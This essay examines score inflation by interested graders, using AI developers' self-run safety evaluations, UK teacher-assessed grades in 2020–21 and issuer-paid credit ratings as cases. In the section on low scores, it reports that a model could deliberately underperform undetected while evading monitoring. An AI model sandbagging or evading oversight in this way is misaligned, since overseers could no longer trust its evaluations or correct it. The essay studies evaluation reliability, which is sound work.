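# Score inflation when evaluators share incentives with the systems they grade

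## What it means for a grader to share an interest with the thing graded

Score inflation means giving a performance a better result than a neutral grader would. It tends to occur when the grader gains from a good grade. Teachers who mark their own pupils are in this position, as are rating agencies that depend on fees from the borrowers they rate and drug companies that run the trials of their own drugs. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) entered the same position when they began testing their own models for danger before selling them.

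For example, the AI company Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 5, a language model it released in July 2026, could replace the few world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new chemical or biological weapon. Anthropic calls this level of ability CB-2. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Opus 5 did about as well on the automated biology tests as Claude Mythos 5, an earlier model, and slightly better on some of them. Anthropic still ranked Opus 5 below Mythos 5 in this field, and below the CB-2 threshold. It relied partly on an experiment in which a model had to plan a 24-hour, $10,000 protein-design campaign and deliver 30 designs. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 in its only run. An early version of Opus 5 had two runs. In one it delivered 17 unranked designs after giving up part of the goal, and in the other it delivered nothing and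 went silent for the last eight hours.

The verdict may well be right. But Anthropic built the model, chose the tests, ran most of them and decided what the results meant. It also earns money from a model only after clearing it for sale. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) lists the price of a later model as $8 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $40 per million of output. Anyone who must act on such a verdict needs to decide how much a favourable result from an interested grader shows.

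A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do dangerous things, whether it tends to do them, or whether the safeguards around it hold. When developers release a new model, they publish a system card that covers the tests, the scores and the reasons for the release. The card for Opus 5 is more than 190 pages long. Much of it applies Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of rules the company wrote for itself, which includes thresholds such as CB-2.

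### Graders, choices and yardsticks

An interested grader is a person or organisation that gains when the thing it grades does well. Checking whether its results are inflated requires a reference measure, which is a neutral result to compare them with. Discretion is the choices that a grading procedure leaves to the grader. Leniency is the part of score inflation that comes from the grader's choices, deliberate or not. The rest comes from things nobody chose, such as a lucky draw of questions.

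Anthropic had wide discretion in the Opus 5 case. It had no formula for weighing three protein-design runs against a battery of automated scores. For a different threshold, on whether AI could take over AI research itself, the company's most important evidence was its own staff's experience of working with the model. An earlier verdict of this kind, on a model from February 2026, had rested mainly on a survey of 16 Anthropic staff, according to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* by METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. METR objected to the survey's sample size and framing, among other faults, and concluded that the answers provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. Wide discretion does not prove leniency, since a neutral grader with the same evidence might have reached the same verdict, but it allows a grader to be very lenient without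 breaking a rule.

An evaluation is first-party if the model's developer runs it, and third-party if an organisation other than the developer or its customer runs it, whoever pays. Anthropic ran most of the Opus 5 tests itself, while the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran some of the hacking tests. Some work falls between the two. The biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics helped create a test of RNA design and marked the model's answers against the rubric it uses for human candidates, but Anthropic ran the model and drew the conclusion about risk. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, treats developing, conducting and interpreting a test as separate steps, and finds that a developer has a conflict of interest in all three. It adds that an outside evaluator who depends on developers for business also has a reason to please them.

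A grader can deliberately inflate a score by recording a result it knows to be wrong. Checking the original records or repeating the measurement can expose this.

A shared interest can also inflate scores through unconscious benefit of the doubt, which leaves no document showing intent. Someone who already thinks Opus 5 is the weaker model will attribute two failed runs to a lack of ability, while someone else will attribute them to an unfinished version performing below its usual level. Both are honest, and two runs are too few to show which is right.

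Selection, meaning the grader's choice of which tests to run and which results to publish, is harder to see because every published number may be accurate. For Opus 5, Anthropic ran no expert red-teaming, in which specialists try to draw dangerous help out of a model, and no uplift trials, which measure how much a model improves what people can do. Its reason was that Opus 5 did not go beyond Mythos 5, but such tests might have checked whether that was true. Selection can also affect an outsider's work. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it wanted to protect information that could speed up other developers. That is a respectable reason, but outside readers still cannot tell whether the missing evidence was favourable.

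### When the lenient result is a low score

Unlike in a school exam, leniency lowers the score on a test of dangerous capability, because the developer benefits from a finding that the model cannot do the dangerous thing. One way to get that finding is to put less effort into elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do through better prompts, more time, more tools or repeated attempts.

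Anthropic's results on ExploitBench give a sense of how much a small change in testing can raise a score. ExploitBench tests how far a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and divides an attack into 16 measurable abilities. Working without interruption, Opus 5 demonstrated an average of 9.62 abilities. The average rose modestly, to 10.14, when the testing software prompted the model to keep trying each time it stopped early. Anthropic reported both figures. It also raised the time limit from 5 hours to 12, but did not build custom software around the model to improve its scores, as a determined attacker might.

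Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that safety evaluations give only a lower bound on the risk, because testers cannot always elicit a model's full capabilities. They also distinguish the pre-mitigation model, which refuses nothing, from the post-mitigation model, which has its safeguards in place, and report that companies rarely evaluate both. Confusing the two makes the developer look better, because a model that declines to answer a question about viruses scores zero, just like one that does not know the answer. Bowen and colleagues found that in one set of hacking tests by Meta, models supposedly running without guardrails still refused requests. Anthropic guarded against this in its biology tests by including a version of Opus 5 without safeguards and reporting the highest score that any version achieved.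 Both choices work against the company's interest, so they count in its favour.

In tests of safeguards, the welcome result is again a high score, in this case a high refusal rate, which weak attacks will produce. A "favourable" score therefore has to mean one that favours release, whether it is high or low.

A model can also cause its own low capability score. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in tests where OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring, the model could deliberately underperform without being detected. That would make a dangerous model look safe even if no one was lenient.

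### What a gap between two results contains

Suppose that an interested grader's result is better than the reference measure. It is tempting to call the whole difference leniency. The difference has four possible parts:

observed gap = leniency + real difference in performance + difference in test format + chance

Schools in England are a clear example. Teachers used to assess pupils at the end of each stage of schooling, and the same pupils also sat national tests. Lee and Newton (2021), in *Systematic divergence between teacher and test-based assessment*, reviewed 22 studies from England and abroad that compare teachers' assessments with tests. They warn that a gap between the two does not prove bias. Teachers in England drew on work from the whole course, while the test measured performance at one moment, so the two may have measured different things. Pupils may also have improved between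 the two assessments, or cared more about one of them. The test used as the reference may also be biased.

In a hypothetical example, a developer reports that its model refused 92 of 100 harmful requests. An outside laboratory tests the publicly sold version with 100 requests of its own and counts 80 refusals. To separate the causes of the 12-point gap, the laboratory then changes one thing at a time.

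| Who runs and marks the test | Whose requests | Which version of the model | Refusals out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Laboratory's | On public sale | 80 |
| Laboratory | Laboratory's | The one the developer tested | 83 |
| Laboratory | Developer's | The one the developer tested | 87 |
| Developer | Developer's | The one the developer tested | 92 |

The version the developer tested refuses slightly more often, which accounts for 3 points. The developer's requests are also easier to recognise as harmful, which accounts for another 4. The last 5 points appear when the only change is who runs and marks the test, so they reflect leniency or chance.

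With 100 requests in each run, the difference between 87 and 92 could easily be chance. The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from an international network of government AI-testing bodies, gives a score of 83 out of 100 a 95% confidence interval of 74 to 89, allowing for a fresh set of similar questions. For that 5-point difference, the margin of error is more than 8 points either way, treating the two runs as independent samples. With 1,000 requests in each run, the margin would shrink to under 3 points, and the same gap would be hard to dismiss as chance. The laboratory could instead re-mark the developer's saved answers, which requires no new runs. If it counts 87 refusals where the developer counted 92, chance in the model's behaviour cannot explain the difference, and people can read the disputed answers one by one.

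But if the developer had several sets of requests available and picked the easy one, the 4 points for format came from a grader's choice, so by definition they count as leniency. The same is true of the 3 points if the developer chose to test its most cautious version. We can't tell from the scores alone whether this happened. We also need to know what else the developer could have tested, and preferably what it promised to test before it saw any results.

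### Four comparisons that can isolate leniency

Outside invented examples, researchers can rarely change one thing at a time, so they look for situations where some of the other factors already stay the same.

One way to detect score inflation is to compare results before and after a change of grader, such as when teachers' grades replaced cancelled exams in the UK in 2020. A jump in results at such a change is hard to attribute to the pupils, because they do not all improve in one summer. However, a new grader often brings a new format, which could also affect the results.

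Comparing two graders' judgements of the same object controls for real differences in performance, and for format if both use the same test. The comparison works only if the graders are independent. Lee and Newton note that the English teachers could see the test results before finalising their judgements, which may have inflated agreement. Even so, teacher and test placed only 63% of 14-year-olds at the same level in science. The teacher's level was lower than the test's for 21% and higher for 16%, so on this evidence teachers were not usually generous, although studies from other countries found over-rating much more common than under-rating. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is an example from AI. After seeing a private version of Anthropic's August 2026 report, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models was low, but thought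 it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. That possibility matters more to a regulator than the agreement that risk was low.

Researchers can also compare the same kind of test under different funders, such as trials of one drug paid for by its manufacturer or by a public body. If the methods match but the manufacturer's trials report better results on average, that suggests leniency. However, funders choose their projects, and a company that pays only for trials it expects to succeed will get good results even if the people running them aren't lenient.

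A back-check is an independent repeat of a randomly chosen audit or measurement to test its accuracy. Researchers used back-checks on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Random selection prevents the first grader from steering the checker towards its best work. However, a factory may run cleaner on the day of the second visit, so the gap between the two results can include a real difference in performance. This problem is easier to avoid with an AI model, because the developer can store the exact version tested and provide it for the repeat.

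### Two warning signs

Sometimes there is no reference measure, and the only evidence is the pattern of an interested grader's results. Bunching just above a pass mark can be a sign of inflation. Neutral marking should produce about as many narrow passes as narrow failures, whereas a grader who raises borderline scores to a pass produces more narrow passes and fewer narrow failures. Bunching can also have innocent causes, because people who know the pass mark may aim for it and stop there.

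In evaluations of dangerous capabilities, results just below the threshold are the suspicious ones, and Anthropic has reported several. In June 2026 it judged Mythos 5 to be below the CB-2 threshold, but called the judgement much less clear than for previous models. Opus 5 followed in July. In September Anthropic concluded, with some uncertainty, that its next models had not crossed the threshold either, and in November it concluded the same about Mythos 5.2. These verdicts are too few to establish that results cluster just below the threshold, and a capability that rises gradually would spend some time there anyway. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agrees with the November verdict on biology, disputes the one on AI research, and calls marginal decisions of this sort "a function of vibes". More usefully, he argues that Anthropic should make clear what higher number would have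 triggered the biology threshold. Until it does, nobody can measure how close its results are to that threshold.

The threshold for AI research involves a number. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version of the report, Anthropic acknowledged that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2, although it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. An honest measurement can produce that figure, but it is so close to the threshold that small choices about what to count determine which side the result falls on.

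The other warning sign is that the grader's results move further from the reference measure as the stakes rise, which should happen if the grader's interest drives the leniency. The reference measure has to cover both high-stakes and low-stakes cases, because people may also perform better when the stakes are higher.

When a developer grades its own AI model, its stake in the result depends on how much it would lose from an unfavourable verdict. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached "Critical", the level of hacking ability at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems. This unfavourable finding about its own product is evidence against assuming that interested graders always find what suits them. But OpenAI released the model the same day, with stronger protections and costly monitoring, so it lost less by the admission than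 it would have if the finding had kept Astra off the market.

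## Teacher-set grades in the UK, 2020 and 2021

In March 2020 the UK's governments cancelled the summer exams because of the COVID-19 pandemic, and teachers set their own students' grades that year and again in 2021. In England, Wales and Northern Ireland these grades were mainly for GCSEs, which students take at about 16, and A levels, which they take at about 18, usually in three subjects. Universities use A levels to choose between applicants. In a normal year, examiners who have never met the students mark most of the papers. For two years, graders with a stake in the results replaced these examiners across a whole country, and the 2019 exam results provide a baseline.

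### Two years, two different tasks

In 2020, schools and colleges in England had to submit the grade each student would most likely have got if the exams had gone ahead. Ofqual, England's exams regulator, called these centre assessment grades (a "centre" is a school or college). Stratton, Zanin and Noden (2021) describe the rules in *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020*, a study for Ofqual. Two teachers had to sign off the grades in each subject, and the head had to declare that they were accurate. Schools were not supposed to tell students or parents the grades before results day. Ofqual meant to adjust the grades with a statistical model, but abandoned that plan in August and gave each student the higher of the teacher's grade and the adjusted one, which for most students was the teacher's.

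In 2021 teachers judged work that students had done, instead of predicting exam results. These teacher-assessed grades covered only the parts of the course that the school had managed to teach. Schools chose the evidence, which could include mock exams, class tests and coursework, so teachers had new choices about which tests to set and which results to count. They typically used four to six pieces of work per grade, according to Ofqual's *Teacher Assessed Grades in summer 2021* (2022), which reports a survey of 1,785 teaching staff. Exam boards checked samples of the work.

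Teachers had little money to gain from high grades, but they had other reasons to want them. A low grade could cost a student they knew a university place, and it could bring complaints from parents. Schools use good results to attract pupils, which matters especially to independent schools because they depend on fees. *Exam Results, Fairness, & Trust*, an opinion piece, attributes over-prediction in state schools to accountability measures, pressure from senior leaders and attempts to motivate students. Accountability mattered less than usual in these two years, because the government did not publish school league tables based on the grades. But generosity also seemed to carry little risk in 2020. Stratton and colleagues suggest that teachers may have expected Ofqual's model to lower any inflated grades, or may even have inflated grades to protect their students from the model.

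### How far grades rose

Ofqual's *Guide to AS and A level results for England, 2021* (2021) gives the share of A-level entries at grade A or above in three UK nations.

| | 2019 (exams) | 2020 (teachers) | 2021 (teachers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | 25.2% | 38.1% | 44.3% |
| Wales | 27.0% | 41.8% | 48.3% |
| Northern Ireland | 30.9% | 43.3% | 50.8% |

Results changed most at the very top of the scale. The share of A-level students in England with three A* grades, the highest possible, rose from 1.6% in 2019 to 4.3% in 2020 and 6.9% in 2021.

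Stratton and colleagues found that A-level grades in England rose by an average of about half a grade in 2020. They converted the grades into numbers, from 0 for a fail to 6 for an A*, and calculated the mean for 18-year-olds taking three A levels. It was 3.60 in 2018, 3.55 in 2019 and 4.06 in 2020. The mean GCSE grade, on a scale from 0 to 9, rose by 0.4.

Chance cannot explain a jump of that size across hundreds of thousands of entries, when the A-level mean had moved by only 0.05 the year before. The students of 2020 are also unlikely to have learned much more than those of 2019, since schools had taught almost all of the course when they closed. The 2021 figures are harder to interpret because those students had lost months of normal teaching, some far more than others, but their teachers graded them only on what they had covered.

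In Scotland, which has its own qualifications, teachers also estimated grades in 2020. The exam authority lowered many of their estimates, but the Scottish government restored them a week later. The share of entries graded A to C in Highers, the main qualification for university entrance, rose from about 75% in 2019 to about 89% in 2020. It then fell to about 87% in 2021, while grades in the other UK nations rose again.

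When exams returned, Ofqual lowered grades in two steps. In 2022 it aimed for a point about midway between the 2019 and 2021 grades, and in 2023 for something close to the 2019 standard. That year, the share of A-level entries in England graded A or above was within two percentage points of the 2019 figure. In the latest results, from August 2026, 8.8% of A-level entries in Northern Ireland received an A* (The Irish Times, 2026, *Rise in share of students in Northern Ireland getting top grades*). *GCSE results 2026* (Tes, 2026) reports that GCSE pass rates in English and maths fell for the fifth year in a row. The last three falls came after the planned return was complete, so they probably have another cause.

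Ofqual decided in advance roughly where national results should land after 2021, and exam boards set the grade boundaries to match. The fall in grades therefore reflects Ofqual's decision much more than what the students of 2020 and 2021 would have scored, so it is a poor measure of how generous their teachers were.

### Differences between types of school

Independent schools had the most at stake, so they are an obvious place to look for signs of self-interest. A* grades made up 16.1% of their A-level results in 2019, 27.4% in 2020 and 39.5% in 2021, according to Tes' *GCSE and A level results 2021* (2021). These raw shares can mislead because independent schools have many students close to the top grades, so even a uniform rise in grades would move more of their students into them.

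Lee (2021), in Ofqual's *Summer 2021 student-level equalities analysis*, partly addressed this problem by comparing A-level students with similar earlier GCSE results. Lee compared each school type with academies, which are state schools that run independently of local councils. The table below gives the gaps in the chance of an A or above, in percentage points. The last column, from Ofqual's guide to the 2021 results, gives the proportional growth in each type's share of such grades, without adjusting for earlier results.

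| Type of school or college | Gap with academies, 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | Growth in share at A or above, 2020 to 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent school | +10 | +10 | +15 | 15.2% |
| Secondary comprehensive | −1 | 0 | 0 | 18.7% |
| Further education college | −6 | −3 | −6 | 21.4% |
| Sixth form college | −1 | −3 | −6 | 12.0% |
| Academy | – | – | – | 15.8% |

Between 2019 and 2021 the independent-school gap widened by 5.1 points, almost entirely in the second year. Yet comprehensives and further education colleges had faster proportional growth than independent schools. Both are true because proportional growth depends on the starting level. For example, a school that rises from 60% to 69% gains nine points, or 15%, while one that rises from 20% to 24% gains only four points, or 20%. Neither measure alone shows which teachers were more generous.

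The average grade is a better guide because it doesn't depend on how many students are near one particular boundary. By this measure, the independent-school gap widened by 0.11 of a grade between 2019 and 2021, or about one extra grade for every nine entries. Over the same period, Lee's estimate for an otherwise average entry rose by 0.88 of a grade. The extra rise at independent schools was therefore about an eighth as large as the general rise. It could have been somewhat larger if their best students' grades had not been capped at A*.

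Even this small difference has several possible causes. Barnaby Lenon, chair of the Independent Schools Council, told Tes that independent schools had very good online teaching from the beginning. Lenon speaks for an interested party, but his explanation is plausible. Lee concludes that nobody can separate the effect of the grading from that of the pandemic. Class size may also matter. Stratton and colleagues found that in 2020 the average A-level grade rose by 0.77 in subjects that few students at a school were taking, compared with 0.47 in other subjects, perhaps because teachers of small groups had less past data to guide their judgement. Lee's comparison of school types does not account for group size. It also lacks GCSE results for 26.5% of the independent-school entries in 2021, compared with 2.1% at academies, although those proportions had changed little since 2019.

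Ofqual's two analyses give conflicting results for 2020. Lee found that the gap for independent schools did not widen. Stratton and colleagues found that independent school students' odds of an A or above (the chance of getting one divided by the chance of not getting one) were 1.29 times those of similar students at mainstream state schools in 2019 and 1.98 times in 2020. The two analyses used different samples, comparison groups and statistical methods. FFT Education Datalab (2021), a research group, asked Ofqual to let outsiders rerun the 2021 analysis to see how far the results depended on such choices. Until someone does, the 2020 evidence on independent schools is too weak to support a claim either way.

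Most other patterns held steady in 2020. Earlier results were still by far the best predictor of a student's grade, and predicted it slightly better than before. At A level, all the other student and school characteristics that Stratton and colleagues examined together explained less than 1% of the variation in grades. The clearest change was that boys' lead at A level over girls with similar earlier results shrank from more than 0.2 of a grade in 2019 to 0.06 in 2020.

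This stability suggests that the rise did not come from a minority of unscrupulous schools, since that would have pushed schools' results further apart. The differences between schools shrank, partly because more grades were bunched near the top of the scale. But stability is not evidence against a motive that all teachers shared, because the gaps between groups would have looked much the same if every teacher in England had added half a grade out of self-interest.

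### Giving everyone a good day

A more innocent explanation comes from Ofqual's 2020 interviews with teachers about how they decided grades, which Stratton and colleagues summarise. A class usually contains several students who could get a particular grade if all went well. In a normal year, some of them miss it because they panic, revise too little or get questions that don't suit them. The teachers could not know which students would have underperformed, so they gave each student the grade he or she could have got on a good day.

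Suppose ten students each have a 60% chance of an A. Exams would produce about six As. A teacher who assumes each student would have a good day would award ten, even though no grade looks unreasonable on its own.

The instructions alone may not explain this. An A is the most likely grade for each of the ten, but the same instructions should also have lowered some grades. Suppose the class has ten more students, each with a 40% chance of an A.

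| Students | Expected As from exams | As if the teacher awards the most likely grade | As if the teacher credits everyone with a good day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten with a 60% chance | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Ten with a 40% chance | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Whole class | 10 | 10 | 20 |

In this class, a teacher who follows the instructions exactly grades some students too high and others too low, but the errors cancel out in the total. The total rises only when the teacher resolves doubts in the student's favour. Even a teacher with nothing to gain might be lenient in this way, because giving a student too low a grade seems worse than giving one too high.

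*On using generosity to combat unreliability* (Benton, 2021), by a researcher at the exam organisation Cambridge Assessment, calculates how far such caution would raise grades. The calculation starts from reliability, the share of the variation in results that reflects real differences between students. Benton estimated this at 0.925 for a full A level and 0.72 for teachers' forecasts, basing the second figure on how closely forecasts made in 2014 matched the exam results that followed. A less reliable method leaves more students with a lower grade than they deserve, unless the grader compensates by giving more high grades. Benton calculated how many more high grades would be needed to keep the number of under-graded students as low as in an exam year.

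By this estimate, giving students the benefit of the doubt would have raised the share of entries graded A or above from 25.5% (a national figure for 2019, slightly higher than England's) to 36.2%. Teachers put forward 37.6%, so benefit of the doubt could account for 10.7 of the 12.1 percentage points, or nearly nine-tenths of the rise.

Benton's calculation fits less well at lower grades. The table compares it with the grades that students in England finally received in 2020, using figures from Ofqual's guide and from Tes. The final share at A or above is half a percentage point higher than the share in teachers' grades, partly because some students received an adjusted grade that was better than the one their teacher gave.

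| Grade | Share at this grade or above, 2019 | Benton's calculation for 2020 | Final grades in England, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25.5% | 36.2% | 38.1% |
| B | 51.6% | 62.2% | 65.4% |
| C | 75.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

At C or above, this kind of caution accounts for 6.8 of the 11.7 points, or about 58%. Benton also found that at the lowest grades, teachers were more generous than the rule would justify.

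Benton's rule is also a very generous starting point, which Benton calls the logical maximum for benefit of the doubt. It would have given 14.2% of entries an A*, and more than half of those would have gone to students whose true level was lower. A teacher who wanted to get as many grades right as possible would have given fewer As than usual, about 21.9%, because it takes strong evidence to justify a rare grade. Benton concedes that the match at the top grades may be a coincidence. Self-interest would also have pushed teachers towards higher grades, so even a perfect match would not show whether they were giving students the benefit of the doubt or serving their own interests.

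Ordinary years provide better evidence for the innocent explanation. Stratton and colleagues cite several studies in which teachers forecast A-level results too generously, and one study put the error at about half a grade, as in 2020. Many of these forecasts went to universities, so teachers had a reason to aim high. But the forecasts that teachers sent to an exam board in 2014 were also too generous, even though they did not determine anyone's grade. This suggests that teachers are optimistic about their students even when little depends on it. Lee and Newton's finding that teachers in England were not usually generous to 14-year-olds in science fits this too, because those teachers were judging current performance, not predicting exam results.

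Optimism about a future exam can't explain the 2021 grades, however. Tes' *GCSEs* (2021) reports that Jill Duffy, chief executive of the exam board OCR, told teachers that potential must not affect grades that year. The share of A-level entries in England at A or above still rose by another 6.2 percentage points, though grades should have fallen if forecasting had been the whole problem. Ofqual suggests that students had many chances to show what they knew, and that teachers gave them some benefit of the doubt. A student who sits four tests and has the worst one ignored will tend to do better than one who sits a single exam. How much of that advantage comes from leniency rather than the format depends on who decided which tests to count and why.

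### Pressure from parents and managers

In 2020, about a third of school staff in an Ofqual survey with 1,234 responses reported "undue pressure" on their professional judgement, according to Booth in the newspaper *Schools Week*. The figure rose to half in 2021, as Booth (2022) reported in *'Stressful and exhausting'*. Grades also rose that year.

Staff reported pressure in both directions in 2021, which complicates a simple account of inflation. Those who described pressure from senior managers often said it was to lower grades, so that results would match those of earlier years. Slightly fewer, but still a substantial number, described pressure to raise them. Managers had reason to fear results that looked too good, because exam boards might query them.

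Parents and students pushed only for higher grades. About a fifth of the staff who described the pressure they felt (140 people) mentioned this. Some had been contacted while they were deciding the grades and reminded what a student needed for the next step. Others only anticipated complaints and appeals. However, 65% of those who answered a separate question said their school had taken effective steps to protect them from outside influence, and a further 15% called the steps partially effective.

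Ofqual also asked what happened to grades between a teacher's first decision and the school's final submission. Among staff who had set grades at that stage, 45% said colleagues' checks had changed at least one of those grades, and 409 people gave reasons.

| Reason for the change | Share of those giving reasons | Usual direction |
|---|---|---|
| General moderation within the school | 37% | Mixed |
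| Matching the school's past results | 29% | Down |
| Student on the border between two grades | 16% | Mostly up |
| Different evidence, or different weight on it | 11% | Mostly up |
| Illness or other special circumstances | 10% | Up |
| Demand from senior managers | 5% | Either |

Past results limited how far grades rose. When staff considered a specific student, grades mostly went up, as they would if teachers gave students the benefit of the doubt without intending to inflate grades. Only 5% attributed a change to a demand from senior managers, so direct instructions were probably not the main cause of the rise.

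These surveys are limited as evidence because staff chose whether to take part, so they may not be typical, and because they were describing their own conduct. On a scale from 0 to 100, their median confidence was 90 that their grades were accurate and 95 that the grades were free from bias. About a fifth of those who added comments at the end worried about inconsistency, mostly at other schools. The comments included stories of students who knew the test content in advance or took a test several times. People who think that they are careful and that others are lenient are unreliable judges of their own leniency, especially if it is unconscious.

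### No exams to compare with

Grades rose a great deal when teachers replaced examiners in 2020 and 2021. The 2020 rise is clearer evidence of the effect of this change, because schools had taught nearly all of the course before they closed. Chance and real improvement can explain very little of that rise, so the remaining explanations are leniency and the difference between predicting a student's grade and measuring it with an exam.

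Nobody can say how much of the leniency came from incentives. A teacher's wish to see students succeed, fear of complaints and honest doubt would all have led to the same generous grade, so Benton's calculation doesn't show that self-interest explains only the remaining tenth of the rise at grade A. At most, the school-type figures suggest how much more generous fee-paying schools were, and they can't measure a motive that schools of every type shared.

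Ofqual could not measure leniency directly because it had no comparable exam results for the same students. Students who were unhappy with their grades could sit exams in autumn 2020, but they had chosen to do so and had had several more months to prepare. A randomly chosen group sitting papers that summer would have given a fair comparison, if the pandemic had allowed it. To find out why teachers were generous, as well as how generous they were, Ofqual would also have needed teachers from other schools, with nothing at stake, to grade the same students from the same evidence.

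## Credit ratings paid for by the borrower

A credit rating is a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay its debt. Companies and governments often borrow by issuing bonds, which pay interest and return the original sum on a fixed date, so these borrowers are called issuers. Three agencies, Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, dominate the business. S&P's grades run from AAA for the safest debt down through AA, A, BBB, BB, B and lower grades to D for debt in default. Plus and minus signs split most grades into smaller steps. Debt rated BBB− or higher is investment grade, and anything lower is speculative grade, or "junk".

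Investors can often compare one agency's rating of a bond with another's, and they eventually find out whether the issuer paid. Ofqual had no second measurement of the students whom teachers graded in 2020.

Ratings let investors compare tens of thousands of bonds on one scale. Regulators also rely on ratings (Becker and Milbourn, 2011, *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*). For example, regulators limit some insurers to investment-grade debt and require banks to keep more or less capital depending on the ratings of their assets. In 2020 the US Federal Reserve used ratings in its rules on which company bonds it could buy during the pandemic (Mandel, 2020, *Credit Rating Agencies*). A higher rating therefore brings an issuer more buyers and a lower interest rate.

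Rating agencies at first charged the investors who used their ratings. This became difficult once subscribers could share copies, and agencies began charging issuers in the early 1970s, as cheap photocopying spread. By 2008 S&P charged most companies up to 0.0425% of the sum they were raising, with a minimum of $67,500, so a $500 million bond could earn it about $212,500.

### The same bond, before and after the switch

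Moody's began charging bond issuers for ratings in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) used this gap to test whether ratings depended on who paid for them. In *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, they compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978.

| Bonds issued | Who paid Moody's | Who paid S&P | Average ratings of the same bond |
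|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 to mid-1974 | Issuers | Investors | Moody's higher |
| Mid-1974 to 1978 | Issuers | Issuers | No difference |

Moody's ratings are the baseline, although borrowers paid Moody's throughout the period. The comparison works if Moody's standards stayed consistent, even if its ratings were inaccurate. Anything that changed the outlook for borrowers in 1974 should have moved both agencies' ratings, so a rise at S&P alone suggests that something changed at S&P. The comparison can't show which agency's ratings were more accurate before S&P began charging borrowers.

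S&P's ratings rose by about 20% of a rating category on average, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a whole category. Jiang and colleagues estimate that this cut the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, saving the typical issuer $51,000 a year, or more than $222,000 in 2010 dollars.

S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had weaker credit and therefore more to gain from a better rating. A harmless change of method in 1974 would probably have affected the other bonds too. This makes the study better evidence about incentives than the UK grades, where every teacher had some reason to be generous.

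Ratings could still be inflated if investors paid for them again instead of borrowers, because some investors also benefit from high ratings. Becker and Milbourn point out that people who already own a bond may not want a downgrade, because their accounts would show a loss. Funds allowed to hold only highly rated debt would also like generous ratings. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Did Asset Complexity Trigger Ratings Bias?*, think this second conflict would do limited damage, because a fund that finds one high rating still considers the lower ones when deciding what to pay for the debt. They worry more that too few investors would buy ratings, because each would hope to learn them from someone else.

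Ahmed (2014), in *Competition in lending and credit ratings*, uses an economic model to defend charging issuers for ratings. In the model, a company's willingness to pay for a rating is a sign of its quality, and an agency whose ratings are uninformative can lose its best clients to banks, which investigate borrowers themselves. Ahmed concludes that outcomes are more efficient when issuers pay than when investors do. However, Ahmed assumes that the agency is truthful in whatever it discloses, so the model cannot be used to determine whether issuers' fees make agencies lenient.

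### Judgement on top of the model

A 20% shift is small compared with what happened in the newer market for collateralized debt obligations (CDOs) before the 2008 financial crisis. A CDO is a pool of loans or bonds whose income goes to investors in layers, called tranches. The bottom tranche takes the first losses, so the top one can earn an AAA rating even if many of the underlying loans are risky. The larger the AAA tranche, the more cheaply the bank that assembled the CDO can fund it.

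S&P used a computer model to estimate how much of each CDO deserved an AAA rating, but its analysts could depart from that estimate. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) used the agency's own estimates as an unusual reference measure for 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007. Analysts adjusted the AAA share upward in 84% of cases, and on average the adjustments added 12.1 percentage points.

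Analysts made the largest adjustments where the model rated the least of the pool AAA. In the fifth of CDOs with the lowest model results, the model rated 42.6% of the pool AAA, and the analysts raised that by 26.8 percentage points to 69.4%. In the top fifth, where about 85% of the pool was AAA, they added essentially nothing.

Analysts may have good reasons to overrule a model, such as an experienced manager or insurance against losses. Griffin and Tang tested several such reasons and found that they did not explain the adjustments. The CDOs with the largest upward adjustments also suffered worse downgrades up to July 2009, whereas adjustments based on useful extra knowledge should have made the ratings more accurate. The agencies' defence that nobody foresaw the housing crash does not explain the gap either, because a mistaken forecast in the model would have distorted its result but not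 the analysts' decision to go beyond that result.

S&P also departed from its own standard for AAA. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the CDOs it rated AAA met only its AA standard. Allowing for both departures, Griffin and Tang calculate that the average AAA tranche had only enough protection against losses for a BBB rating. In the 2009 version of their paper, they estimate that the 916 deals were overvalued by about $86 billion in total as a result.

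### How shopping inflates honest ratings

An issuer can obtain an inflated rating even when no agency is lenient, by asking several agencies for a preliminary view and publishing only the best one. This practice is known as rating shopping.

Suppose every agency is honest but sometimes errs by one step. Each agency has a 5% chance of rating a simple bond one step too high and a 5% chance of rating it one step too low. For a complex product, each of those chances is 25%. One agency's errors cancel out over many ratings. The table shows how the average published rating changes if the agencies err independently and the issuer always picks the highest rating.

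| Agencies consulted | Average inflation, simple bond | Average inflation, complex product |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 steps | 0 steps |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.76 |

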